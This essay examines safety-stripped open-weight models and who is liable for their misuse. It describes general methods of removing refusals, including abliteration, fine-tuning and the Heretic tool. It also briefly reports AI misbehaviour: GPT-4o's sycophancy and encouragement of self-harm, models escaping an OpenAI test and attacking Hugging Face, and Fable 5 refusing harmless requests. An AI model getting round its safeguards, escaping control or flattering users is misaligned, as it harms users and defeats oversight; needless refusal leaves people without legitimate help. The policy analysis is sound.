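# Responsibility and disclosure rules for sharing open-weight AI models with their safeguards removed

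## What safety-stripped models are and how they spread

A safety-stripped model is an AI model that someone has deliberately altered so that it no longer refuses requests its developer trained it to refuse. It is made from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People who publish stripped copies usually label them "uncensored" or "abliterated", and by 2026 public websites offered thousands of them for free. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on its maker's computers, so the maker can watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody has that oversight of a stripped model on a private laptop. Several people who may never have met helped put the model there, and there is disagreement about which of them should be responsible for what it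 does.

### Weights and refusals

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story published by Michigan Public, compares them to knobs and dials in a machine. The weights are stored as ordinary files. The developer group Dolphin, for example, publishes an uncensored model as ten weight files in a 47.2-gigabyte folder, about the space that 24 billion numbers need at two bytes each. Anyone with the files and a large enough computer can run the whole model.

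After its first round of training, on an enormous body of text, a model does not reliably refuse requests. Developers teach it to refuse by fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment commissioned by the British government, the main method rewards the model for answers that human annotators rate well. Developers also write trick prompts that might elicit harmful answers and train the model to resist them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company also filtered harmful content, above all hazardous biology, out of the original training text before teaching the models to refuse.

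How much there is to strip from a model depends on who made it. OpenAI's safeguards work well but not completely. Its larger gpt-oss model gave no unsafe answers about violent crime on the company's older refusal test, which measures how often a model stays within the rules when given harmful requests. On a harder test, closer to real conversations, it stayed safe in 82% of cases about violent crime and 69% of those about non-violent crime. Other developers attempt less. The French company Mistral AI states in *Model weights* that its open models "are not tuned for safety" and leaves moderation to whoever uses them.

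A model's refusals are stored in its weights, along with everything else it has learned. A company that runs a closed model can also filter what goes in and comes out. It can ship such filters with an open-weight model too, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who has the weights can switch them off. The user can also change the trained-in refusals by editing the weights.

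The developer also cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone who used the model. The larger gpt-oss model, which is open-weight, had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the biggest public site for AI models, when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could publish a better version or stop offering the old one, but neither step would change the copies people already have.

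### Ways of removing refusals

Modifiers, the people or companies who alter someone else's weights, use three main methods to make safety-stripped models. Direct weight editing, or "abliteration", suppresses the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal. Fine-tuning retrains the model on examples in which it complies. Merging blends a stripped model with another one, often to improve an ability such as reasoning.

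*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes between the information a model can provide and the information it tends to provide. Stripping safeguards changes the second but does not in itself add knowledge, so a model that never learned much virology will still be a poor virology tutor without its refusals.

It is not always clear whether a model counts as safety-stripped. Casper and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning, such as for a customer-service bot, can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The result may behave like a model that was stripped on purpose. With the Dolphin model, it is unclear how much was removed. The page for *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition*, a copy re-uploaded to Hugging Face by mrrob5011, lists as its parent a "Base" version of a Mistral model, meaning one from before the stage at which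 developers usually teach refusals. Dolphin's makers set out to build the "most uncensored version" they could, yet they may have had few refusals to remove. This would make it hard to apply a rule based on the act of removal, but not one based on how the finished model behaves.

### One model's path from developer to user

OpenAI released gpt-oss, in a larger and a smaller size, on August 5, 2025. On the release page, it warned that "determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass safety refusals", and that it would then have no way to add safeguards or revoke access. To simulate such an attack, OpenAI had also fine-tuned the larger model for biological, chemical and cyber harm, and had concluded that the result stayed below its own threshold for "High" capability. OpenAI therefore knew in general terms what others could do with the model, but had no way of knowing who would do it or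 for what purpose.

The first stripped copy appeared about a day after release. PromptLayer's *Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-BF16-abliterated*, a software vendor's listing of Hugging Face data, dates a stripped copy of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model, to August 6. An account named huihui-ai made it from a version that another account, unsloth, had republished without removing any safeguards. So even the first stripped copy involved a third party between OpenAI and the modifier.

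The modifier, huihui.ai, openly describes its model as a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation to remove refusals". It publishes the model as *huihui_ai/gpt-oss-abliterated* on Ollama, a registry with a companion program that downloads models and runs them on the user's own machine. On the model's page, huihui.ai advises against public-facing commercial use and warns that the output may be unfit for minors. It also makes users "solely responsible for any consequences", disclaims all responsibility itself, and asks for donations in bitcoin.

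The redistributor comes next, and republishes a model that someone else has stripped. In *Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-BF16-abliterated-i1-GGUF*, an account called mradermacher offers the smaller stripped model in 23 compressed versions of 12.1 to 22.3 gigabytes. Compression stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. It is not meant to change what the model will answer. The title includes the word "abliterated", so the redistributor almost certainly knows what the file is. The page comments on the speed and quality of each version and invites requests for other models, but it does not repeat huihui-ai's warnings. It recorded 10,484 downloads in one month.

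The hosts, Hugging Face and Ollama, store the files and can read the labels. They also count downloads, though one person can download a model many times. Ollama's *huihui_ai* profile lists 139,400 downloads for the stripped gpt-oss and 672,800 for a stripped DeepSeek model from the same modifier. Ollama's page for the stripped gpt-oss also gives instructions for starting it inside six applications, including coding assistants. Hosts do not see what anyone asks the model once it has left the site. They also don't hold the only copies, since the same stripped gpt-oss appeared on GitCode, a Chinese site, in September 2025 as huihui-ai's *Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-BF16-abliterated* (2025).

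An application developer may then build the model into a chatbot, a hacking tool or a program that sorts documents. The developer chooses a model that will not refuse and writes its standing instructions. The user is last in the chain, and only the user knows what was requested and why. The CTC article notes that such a user works without an account, logs, filters or terms of service, and that no company can withdraw access.

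Some distribution chains include a model service, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. One such service, Venice.ai, commissioned the Dolphin model described above, made it the default for its customers and also let it circulate freely. Featherless advertises the same model on its *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition* page, promising that users define its ethics. Unlike a redistributor, a model service is technically able to see what its customers ask, though it may choose not to look. Dolphin's own text assigns responsibility to the user: "you are the creator and originator of any content you generate".

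Stripped models are modified and shared in the same ways as ordinary ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads and compressed ones for 4%, while 7% went to models at least two modifications away from an original. A rule aimed at all compression or re-uploading would therefore mostly affect people who don't remove safeguards.

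### The 10a Labs count

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a September 2026 study by the security company 10a Labs, gives the fullest picture of the trade. The company's researchers searched Hugging Face's model and dataset listings in English, Chinese and Japanese for 43 telltale terms and another 12 that needed context. They also went through everything 15 prolific producers had published. They found 17,727 repositories (single pages with their files). OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted these into classes and rejected 30% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 dated from January 2024 to early March 2026 and comprised 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

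No human checked a sample of GPT-5's sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure how often GPT-5 flagged a harmless repository or missed a stripped one. The totals are therefore estimates with an unknown margin of error. The search also had to rely largely on labels, so it would miss a stripped model with a bland name unless the model's producer was among the 15 whose pages the team read in full.

Dividing copies by originals gives the study's best-known figure, 2.4 compressed copies for each stripped model. The 192 originals by huihui-ai account for about 1,800 of the copies, more than nine each, and without them the average falls to about 1.9. Some models count twice. For example, the mradermacher page links to a second repository that holds the same stripped gpt-oss compressed by another method. Repositories also count equally no matter how often people download them. The re-uploaded Dolphin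 model had 4 downloads in a month, while mradermacher's had 10,484.

Stripping and copying are mostly the work of different people. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Production is scattered, with 61% of producers publishing a single stripped model, but three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies.

| Account | Compressed copies | Share of all copies | Stripped models as a share of the account's output |
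|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | 80% |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% | 74% |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% | 6% |

The last column shows how each account chose models, which matters for any argument about blame. Triangle104, which has since disappeared from Hugging Face, selected models whose descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". RichardErkhov converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, including stripped ones. RichardErkhov also describes itself as part of "Team mradermacher", so the three accounts may be only two separate operations.

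10a Labs concludes that taking down an original no longer removes the model, because copies persist under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites. This is very plausible, and the GitCode copy is one example. But the researchers counted copies at one moment and did not follow a takedown to see how much remained available afterwards, or how hard it was to find.

### Growth since removal became automatic

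Until late 2025, removing a model's safeguards required a working knowledge of how language models are built. That November, Heretic, a free program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, automated the process. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original safety-stripped models a month over the preceding 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. In that second period, the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

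Heretic probably explains much but not all of this rise. Models made with the program accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. Around 150 a month were made in other or unidentified ways, still well above the old average. Either the other methods were spreading too, or some Heretic users did not mention the program (about a fifth of all originals carry no sign of the method used). The rise may also have begun before November, which a 22-month average would not show.

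Other counts show a similar pattern, though their totals differ because each author searched for different words and counted different things. NPR found more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, against about 600 in 2024. That tenfold rise is hard to explain by differences in method alone. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported over 6,500 models in July tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". An earlier academic survey by Sokhansanj, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), drew on 8,608 repositories, and tests of a sample showed that the altered models were far more likely to comply with unsafe requests.

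The origin of the models being modified has also changed. Chinese models are the basis for 38% of the repositories in the 10a Labs data and Western models for 57%. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Four-fifths of the Chinese-origin entries derive from Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes this to availability rather than a preference for Chinese models. The choices of individual producers support that explanation, since huihui-ai takes 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while another busy account, MuXodious, takes 83% from Western ones. A duty on original developers that binds only American or European companies would not cover the developers behind close to half of the new repositories.

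### From models to applications

10a Labs searched GitHub, the main public site for program code, to see what people build with stripped models. It narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications that use a stripped model, recommend one or set one as the default. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were document-processing programs.

The researchers classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Their definition covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also the much broader category of content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". They called the other 75% ambiguous and reported no category for plainly harmless applications. Only nine repositories were dedicated malware generators. Most of the projects also seem to have a small following, since the 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's mark of approval,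 or an average of about seven each. The repositories are evidence that people wrote these tools, but not that anyone used them or was hurt by them.

People with malicious aims often act on them when they build tools on an existing model. One GitHub account offered two hacking tools that ran on an existing Dolphin model. The account's owner had not changed the weights, but had adapted the model for hacking through instructions, connected tools and the design of the interface.

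Ease of installation appears to matter more to application developers than the number of models available. The Dolphin family powers 30% of the applications. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's registry, from which developers can add it to a program with one command. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The acceleration began months before Heretic existed, at about the time Ollama matured, but the timing is only suggestive. A mention of Ollama in a program's documentation also does not prove that the stripped model came from its registry, because Ollama is a common way to run any model at home, stripped or not.

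All these figures come from two public websites. 10a Labs did not search the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee, private repositories, or self-hosted models. GitHub's limit of 1,000 results per query also cut off some of the Chinese and Japanese searches. The true totals may well be higher, and people have the least reason to label what they share in the places the search missed.

### A question for each link

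If a user does harm with a stripped model, is anyone else to blame? The application developer or model service chose the model because it would not refuse, and might be partly responsible for that choice. A host stored the file, which was labeled as stripped. Did it have a duty to act? The redistributor made the model small enough to run on a laptop but removed no safeguards, and it is unclear whether that counts as taking part. Can the modifier, who removed the safeguards, pass all responsibility to strangers with a paragraph of warnings? And what responsibility does the original developer have, given that it foresaw the removal and released the weights anyway?

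## The case for holding only the user responsible

Some of the people who make and sell stripped models say that only the user should answer for what a model does. They think it is legitimate to alter a model and publish the result, and they want the law to punish only harmful use. *Uncensored Models*, a 2023 essay by Eric Hartford about stripped models that Hartford made, tells readers, "You are responsible for whatever you do with the output of these models". Hartford, who also makes the Dolphin models, compares stripped models to knives, cars and lighters. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the author of Heretic, and abliteration.ai, a startup that sells access to stripped models, defend the practice for partly different reasons.

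### Ownership and access

Hartford's plainest argument is that a model on someone's own computer is their property and should answer when they ask, just as a toaster toasts when its owner wants toast. Xe Iaso, a software developer, similarly argues in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026) that whoever runs a model sets the policy for it. Iaso adds that many people run models at home or at work because they don't want another company to see their data.

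This is a good argument for altering a model and keeping it private, but a weaker one for publishing the altered copy, which strangers then run on their own computers. Weidmann's argument about power does apply to publishing. He told NPR that power structures will lock in forever if only the powerful have unrestricted models. On this view, a modifier who publishes gives ordinary people something that governments and AI companies already have. Weidmann is also working to keep Heretic available in case Hugging Face and similar sites take abliterated models down.

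Weidmann describes AI as a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and regards criminal use as a consequence of its being a tool. He told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine". Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a plan to build a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, which could draw an isolated person further in. Ordinary tools, such as knives, don't encourage their users in this way. But Hunter was describing demonstrations rather than a measured effect, and models with their safeguards intact can also flatter users, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

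### Refusals as private censorship

When Hartford wrote, many open models learned from ChatGPT's answers and so picked up its refusals. Hartford thought those refusals reflected American popular culture and a progressive political bias, and concluded that Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans each deserve their own model. Weidmann calls safety training "censorship" and objects that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable, which he says creates a stifling intellectual climate.

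People with different politics share the complaint. Reboot's *AI alignment is censorship* describes a hypothetical parent who asks a chatbot about their queer child and gets a lecture for requesting harmful content. The essay also cites DeepSeek's Chinese models, which refuse to answer politically sensitive questions. That is probably the best example for Weidmann's side. Someone who edits a DeepSeek model so that it will discuss Chinese politics has removed refusals its developer put there. A rule against removing refusals would treat that person the same as someone who removed refusals about explosives, unless it distinguished between subjects.

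The censorship argument is much weaker when applied to explosives. Hartford accepts that a public chatbot should resist questions about building bombs and says that spreading bomb instructions "is not a worthy goal". Hartford still defends curiosity, arguing that knowing how to build a bomb is neither illegal nor the same as building one. (Whether the American constitution protects publishing a stripped model is a separate question.) More broadly, Hartford hopes for "composable alignment", in which people start from a model without built-in values and add their own. But modifiers often publish the stripped model without adding new values. Huihui.ai's stripped gpt-oss, for instance, comes with written warnings but leaves any new limits to the user.

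### Work that refusals block

Defenders of stripped models name several kinds of lawful work that refusals get in the way of.

- **Security testing.** Companies hire "red teams" to attack their systems and find the weak points before criminals do. The testers need working attack code, which many models won't write. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help with security research and with catching bad actors. Hunter added that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.
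- **Moderation data.** A filter that recognizes harassment has to learn from examples of harassment. On its *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* page, abliteration.ai offers to generate such training data, including cases that other models refuse to write.
- **Fiction.** Hartford's example is a novel in the manner of *Game of Thrones*, whose characters murder and torture. Hartford also defends erotic roleplay as a legal use, whatever others think of it.
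- **Medicine and research.** When Anthropic released its closed model Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about biology and cybersecurity, according to Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Forward Future's *The refusal nobody tests for* mentions people who lost access to Fable 5 partway through questions about mitochondria, and describes the problem as "a company adjudicating what your work is".

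These needs are real, but the evidence for them is anecdotes and sales material, which don't show how often refusals stop lawful work. The complaints about Fable 5, whose weights the public cannot edit, show that people want a more permissive alternative, but an ordinary open-weight model might be permissive enough. Mistral, for example, does not tune its open models for safety. The case for removing safeguards is strongest where the most capable open model refuses and a more permissive one can't do the job.

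Lawful work doesn't always require a public download, either. Abliteration.ai runs its models on its own service and lets customers write the policies that govern their use. A policy can allow, refuse, rewrite or redact each request, or send it to someone for review, and the reason is recorded in the customer's own logs. The company's slogan is "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." The service largely follows the principle of user responsibility, but even this company sets some limits itself. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

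Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, was not satisfied with the arrangement. Wright quotes him as calling it "alarming" that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

### Security tools and the cost to small developers

Security professionals have long used tools that criminals also use. Metasploit, a free collection of working attack code that testers rely on, has been public for more than twenty years. The law mainly targets the person who breaks into a system. Defenders of user-only responsibility argue that the same approach should apply to a model that can write similar code. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the argument as a slogan: "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI".

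Iaso cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in one of OpenAI's security tests had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which then needed a model willing to discuss the attack. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, likewise treats the incident as evidence against relying on closed systems. The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from a model they control, but it supports stripped models only to the extent that an unaltered open model would have refused to help.

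The comparison with security tools also does not fully support a user-only rule. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, a person who supplies a tool believing that someone will probably use it to commit a computer offense may be guilty as well as the user.

Cost is a more practical objection to putting duties on modifiers. Most producers in the 10a Labs data had published only one stripped model, and many are presumably hobbyists who could not pay for safety tests or legal advice. A broad duty would also cover people who accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it. Someone who adapts a model for customer service would have to test it for hazards unrelated to that job, or stop sharing it. Large companies could afford the expense. The objection is weaker for lighter duties, since a one-line statement that the refusals are gone would cost almost nothing.

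### The July 2026 letter

The wider argument over open-weight models intensified in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had nearly matched the best American models, and some US officials were considering restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, suspected the two companies of using regulation to hold back competitors.

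Two days later 25 companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and let customers control their own data, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find flaws a single company would miss. They acknowledge that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse", but they oppose prohibition and favor "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". OpenAI and Google signed within days, and by August the copy on Microsoft's site listed about 270 names.

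Anthropic did not sign. In a statement on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He proposed instead that all "sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing." Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

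Amodei disputed the letter's claim about defenders. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defense takes years. This seriously weakens the comparison with Metasploit. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, which makes the attack code much less useful, but there is no comparable fix for a population exposed to a new virus.

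Mike Masnick criticized the statement in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). He argued that if testing catches dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, punishing distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He accepted that safety testing matters, but expected a legal mandate to become expensive box-checking that only the largest firms could manage. He added that the United States has usually let a technology proceed and dealt with abuses as they appeared, and that vetting in advance tends to give foreign rivals the market. The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. When a US export-control order led the company to switch off two models worldwide in June, it protested that similar capabilities were widely available elsewhere, which was much the same argument the letter's signatories were now making.

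Masnick's point about distillation is partly misdirected, because Amodei proposed that measure mainly to slow AI development by authoritarian states, not to prevent misuse by individuals. Masnick's point about cost is stronger, although he does not discuss the exemption for less capable models. That exemption would cover most small developers who train their own models, but it might not cover a hobbyist who modifies a very capable one such as Kimi K3. For people who modify models, the most important question is whether a modified copy of a tested model would need a new test, and Anthropic's statement does not address it.

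### Defending open weights without defending stripped ones

The letter contains no defense of removing safeguards. Its signatories praise openness partly because outsiders can "develop safeguards", which is close to the opposite of what Heretic does. Some signatories have a direct interest in stripped models. Venice commissioned one, Featherless advertises it and Ollama distributes others. But most of the 270 names are evidence only of support for open-weight models. CrowdStrike, a security company, was among the first 25 to sign. In November its chief executive, George Kurtz, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic".

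Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, takes a similar position in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*. Ng criticized Anthropic for barring developers from using Fable 5 to build competing language models, but wrote that its limits on hacking and bioweapons "seem well justified on safety grounds". Someone can believe that no company should control access to AI and still want models to refuse some requests.

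Andrew Arditi is less sure. His 2024 research with colleagues showed that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses, and this finding became the scientific basis for abliteration. Asked whether Hugging Face should host the resulting models, he told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." His hesitation is understandable, because his work has helped people understand how refusals function and has also made them easier to remove.

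### Victims without redress

The main objection to holding only the user responsible is that the victim may have nobody to sue. Running a stripped model on a private computer leaves no record with any company, so investigators may never connect a crime to a person. If they do, the person may have no money. Suppose a user causes $1 million of damage, has $20,000, and has a one in ten chance of being identified. On average, the victims will recover $2,000, or 0.2% of their loss. The threat of a lawsuit will also barely deter a user who can expect to pay so little.

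Defenders can reply that prison deters people who have no money. Crimes also leave traces outside the model, such as bank transfers, purchases and messages. NPR reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. This came to light because the person talked about it, not because anyone was monitoring the model. But finding such traces depends on luck, and a prison sentence does not compensate victims.

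A possible remedy follows from Hartford's own comparison with cars. Drivers are responsible for their driving, but most countries also require them to register the car and carry insurance, so that a victim can find the driver and collect compensation. People who download a model face no similar requirement, and it would be hard to introduce one without ending the anonymity that many of them value. A service with paying customers could keep enough records to identify them, but abliteration.ai advertises that it retains no data by default.

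Defenders of the user-only rule are right that being easier to find or richer than the user does not put someone else at fault, and so is not a reason to make them pay. Shifting responsibility from the user to the publisher of the modified model may not even produce a defendant who can pay. Huihui.ai, for example, publishes under an account name and asks for donations in bitcoin.

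## The case for holding modifiers and redistributors liable

Huihui.ai tells users that they alone are responsible for what its stripped models do. The argument against this disclaimer is that the modifier deliberately removed the refusals a developer had trained into the model, then gave the result to strangers. Someone who takes the guard off a power saw and leaves the saw on the sidewalk bears some blame for the next injury, even though another person switched it on.

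Modifiers also know roughly how their models may be misused. Their own warnings against illegal use are evidence of this, as is the press coverage. In a May 2026 client alert, the law firm Akerman described an investigation by the Financial Times and Alice in which a journalist used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The altered model calculated lethal doses of biological agents and wrote working malware. Weidmann reported that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

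The economic argument for liability depends on who could have prevented the harm most easily. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called that person the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued that accident law should tend to make them bear the loss, because someone who has to pay for accidents will take precautions. An original developer can prevent the removal of safeguards only by keeping the weights private, which takes the model away from everyone. A modifier only has to keep the altered copy private or share it with people whose purposes the modifier knows. Redistributors can also avoid the harm easily. Since three accounts made about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, a rule that changed a few people's habits would affect much of the supply.

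The moral argument is harder to apply to models that never had refusals. A company that trains a model and leaves safety to its customers, as Mistral does, may publish something as dangerous as a modified model without having removed any safeguards. If the wrong lies in the danger, the company and the modifier are in the same moral position. The economic argument is weaker against hobbyists than against businesses, which can raise their prices or buy insurance to cover claims. A hobbyist who gives models away earns nothing from the security testers and novelists who find them useful, so even a small risk of a lawsuit could make the hobbyist stop, even when the models do more good than harm.

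### Negligence in an invented case

Suppose a hobbyist in Ohio removes the safeguards from a popular open-weight model and publishes the modified version for free, labeled "uncensored" and with a warning against illegal use. A redistributor compresses it to run on a laptop. A fraudster downloads the compressed copy and uses it to write messages that appear to come from a bank's security department. The original model would have refused to write them. A retired nurse believes the messages and transfers $40,000. The police catch the fraudster, who has already spent the money, and the nurse sues the hobbyist and the redistributor.

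In American law the obvious claim is negligence. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists its four elements: a duty to act as a reasonably prudent person would, a breach of that duty, an actual injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. It gives missing guardrails as an example of what such a claim might concern. The nurse can easily prove the loss, but the other elements are harder to prove.

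**Duty.** American courts generally expect people to take reasonable care not to expose strangers to physical injury. They recognize no general duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, partly because such losses can spread without limit. Exceptions, such as those for some professional advisers, usually depend on a relationship between the two sides, and the hobbyist has never dealt with the nurse. A court could therefore dismiss the nurse's claim before considering any question about AI. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that professional AI developers owe a duty to their customers and may owe one to third parties, but that is weaker support for suing an amateur over lost savings. If the user had instead built a bomb with the model's help and injured a passer-by, the passer-by would have a much better chance of establishing a duty.

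A well-known test for breach compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if P × L is greater than B. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives a version of this formula and notes that scholars dispute it.

Suppose that one in 10,000 downloads leads to a $40,000 fraud and that the hobbyist's model has 10,000 downloads. The expected loss is $40,000. Checking each downloader's identity might prevent half of the fraud, saving $20,000. If the checks cost the hobbyist and the lawful users $6,000 in time and trouble, the hobbyist was negligent to skip them. This assumes that fraudsters who are turned away give up. If nine in ten would download another stripped model instead, the checks save only $2,000, which is less than they cost.

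The same test applies to the redistributor, for whom the precaution is easier. Making a conversion script skip any file with "abliterated" in its title takes very little effort. Compression also let someone with an ordinary laptop run the model, even if, as the redistributor might reply, it added no dangerous ability. How the redistributor chose the model matters too. Triangle104, which sought out models with their safeguards removed, would have a harder time justifying its conduct than RichardErkhov, which converted models of every kind.

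Both defendants could point out that thousands of other people publish stripped models in the same way. Under the English *Bolam* rule, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also discusses, a professional is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts and that stands up to logical scrutiny. American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. In either country, the nurse could argue that a practice is not responsible just because it is popular among people who share stripped models.

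**Causation.** The nurse must show that she would probably have kept her money if the hobbyist had not published the model. This is the weakest part of her claim, apart from the special problem of financial loss. The fraudster could have written the messages without AI, asked an ordinary model for a polite bank notice without mentioning fraud, or used one of the thousands of other stripped models. Each additional stripped model makes it harder to show that any particular one was necessary, so modifiers as a group can add to the danger while each has a good defense.

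Courts do make an exception when two people each independently do enough to cause the same harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house, each fire-setter is liable, even though the other fire would have been enough. The exception probably does not help the nurse, because both fires reached the house, while the other stripped models were not used in the fraud.

She also has to prove which file the fraudster used, which depends on what the police find on the laptop. The redistributor can also argue that the fraudster could have compressed the hobbyist's version without help. Causation would be easier to prove if the fraud required something only a few models could do, such as writing attack code that ordinary models refuse to produce and the fraudster could not have written alone.

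A defendant who helped cause a loss may escape liability if someone else's later act was a "superseding cause", an event so independent that the law treats it as the real source of the harm. Deliberate fraud looks like an obvious candidate. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) gives the example of a third party who finds an elaborate jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its refusals. That person's act may count as a superseding cause, which would make the AI's maker less likely to be liable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* adds that a developer who relies on this argument would have to prove who the user was and that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly also that the safeguards were adequate.

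This defense is weak for a modifier. The fraudster did not have to trick the stripped model, because the hobbyist had already removed the refusals. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which a later act is not a superseding cause if it falls within the risk that the first person created. Publishing a model that will help with anything creates the risk that somebody will ask it for help with a crime.

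The hobbyist's liability depends largely on how specifically they must have foreseen the harm. Anyone could have predicted fraud, even if not this particular fraudster or nurse. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses a proposal by the scholar Lior that courts should ask whether a general type of AI failure was foreseeable. The paper accepts that this test can help establish a duty, but argues that it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties.

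That division could leave the nurse with very little. A jury might assign 90% of the fault to the fraudster, 8% to the hobbyist and 2% to the redistributor. In a state where each defendant pays only their own share, she would receive $3,200 from the hobbyist and $800 from the redistributor. The fraudster would owe the other $36,000 but has no money. Some states would let her collect more from the two who can pay.

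Legislators could make such cases more predictable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) proposes that they clarify how tort law, the law of civil wrongs, applies to people who modify models, or that governments issue voluntary guidance. Courts could consult that guidance when deciding what reasonable care requires. This would make breach easier to prove, since a hobbyist who ignored official advice to check who was downloading a stripped model would look careless. It would not help the nurse prove that the fraudster needed this particular model.

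### Free weights as a product in American law

Under product liability, the nurse would not have to prove carelessness, because a business that sells a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. She would still have to prove causation, and she would face the same problem with financial loss, since this strict form of liability covers injury but not economic loss, as *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) explains. The paper also reports one scholar's conclusion that treating AI systems as products is "partially applicable at best" and that AI is better understood as a service.

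In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a teenager. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* points out that courts have not applied product liability to pure speech. A claim over a model stripped of its refusals would therefore be strongest if it focused on that removal, which is a design decision, rather than on what the model wrote.

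Strict liability traditionally applies to people in the business of selling or distributing products. A hobbyist who offers a free download, unlike the seller of a commercial app, is not in that business. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* predicts that claimants will pursue a company with assets that runs the AI, rather than individuals who share open-source software. A service that charges for access to a model with its safeguards removed therefore faces more legal risk than the person who removed them.

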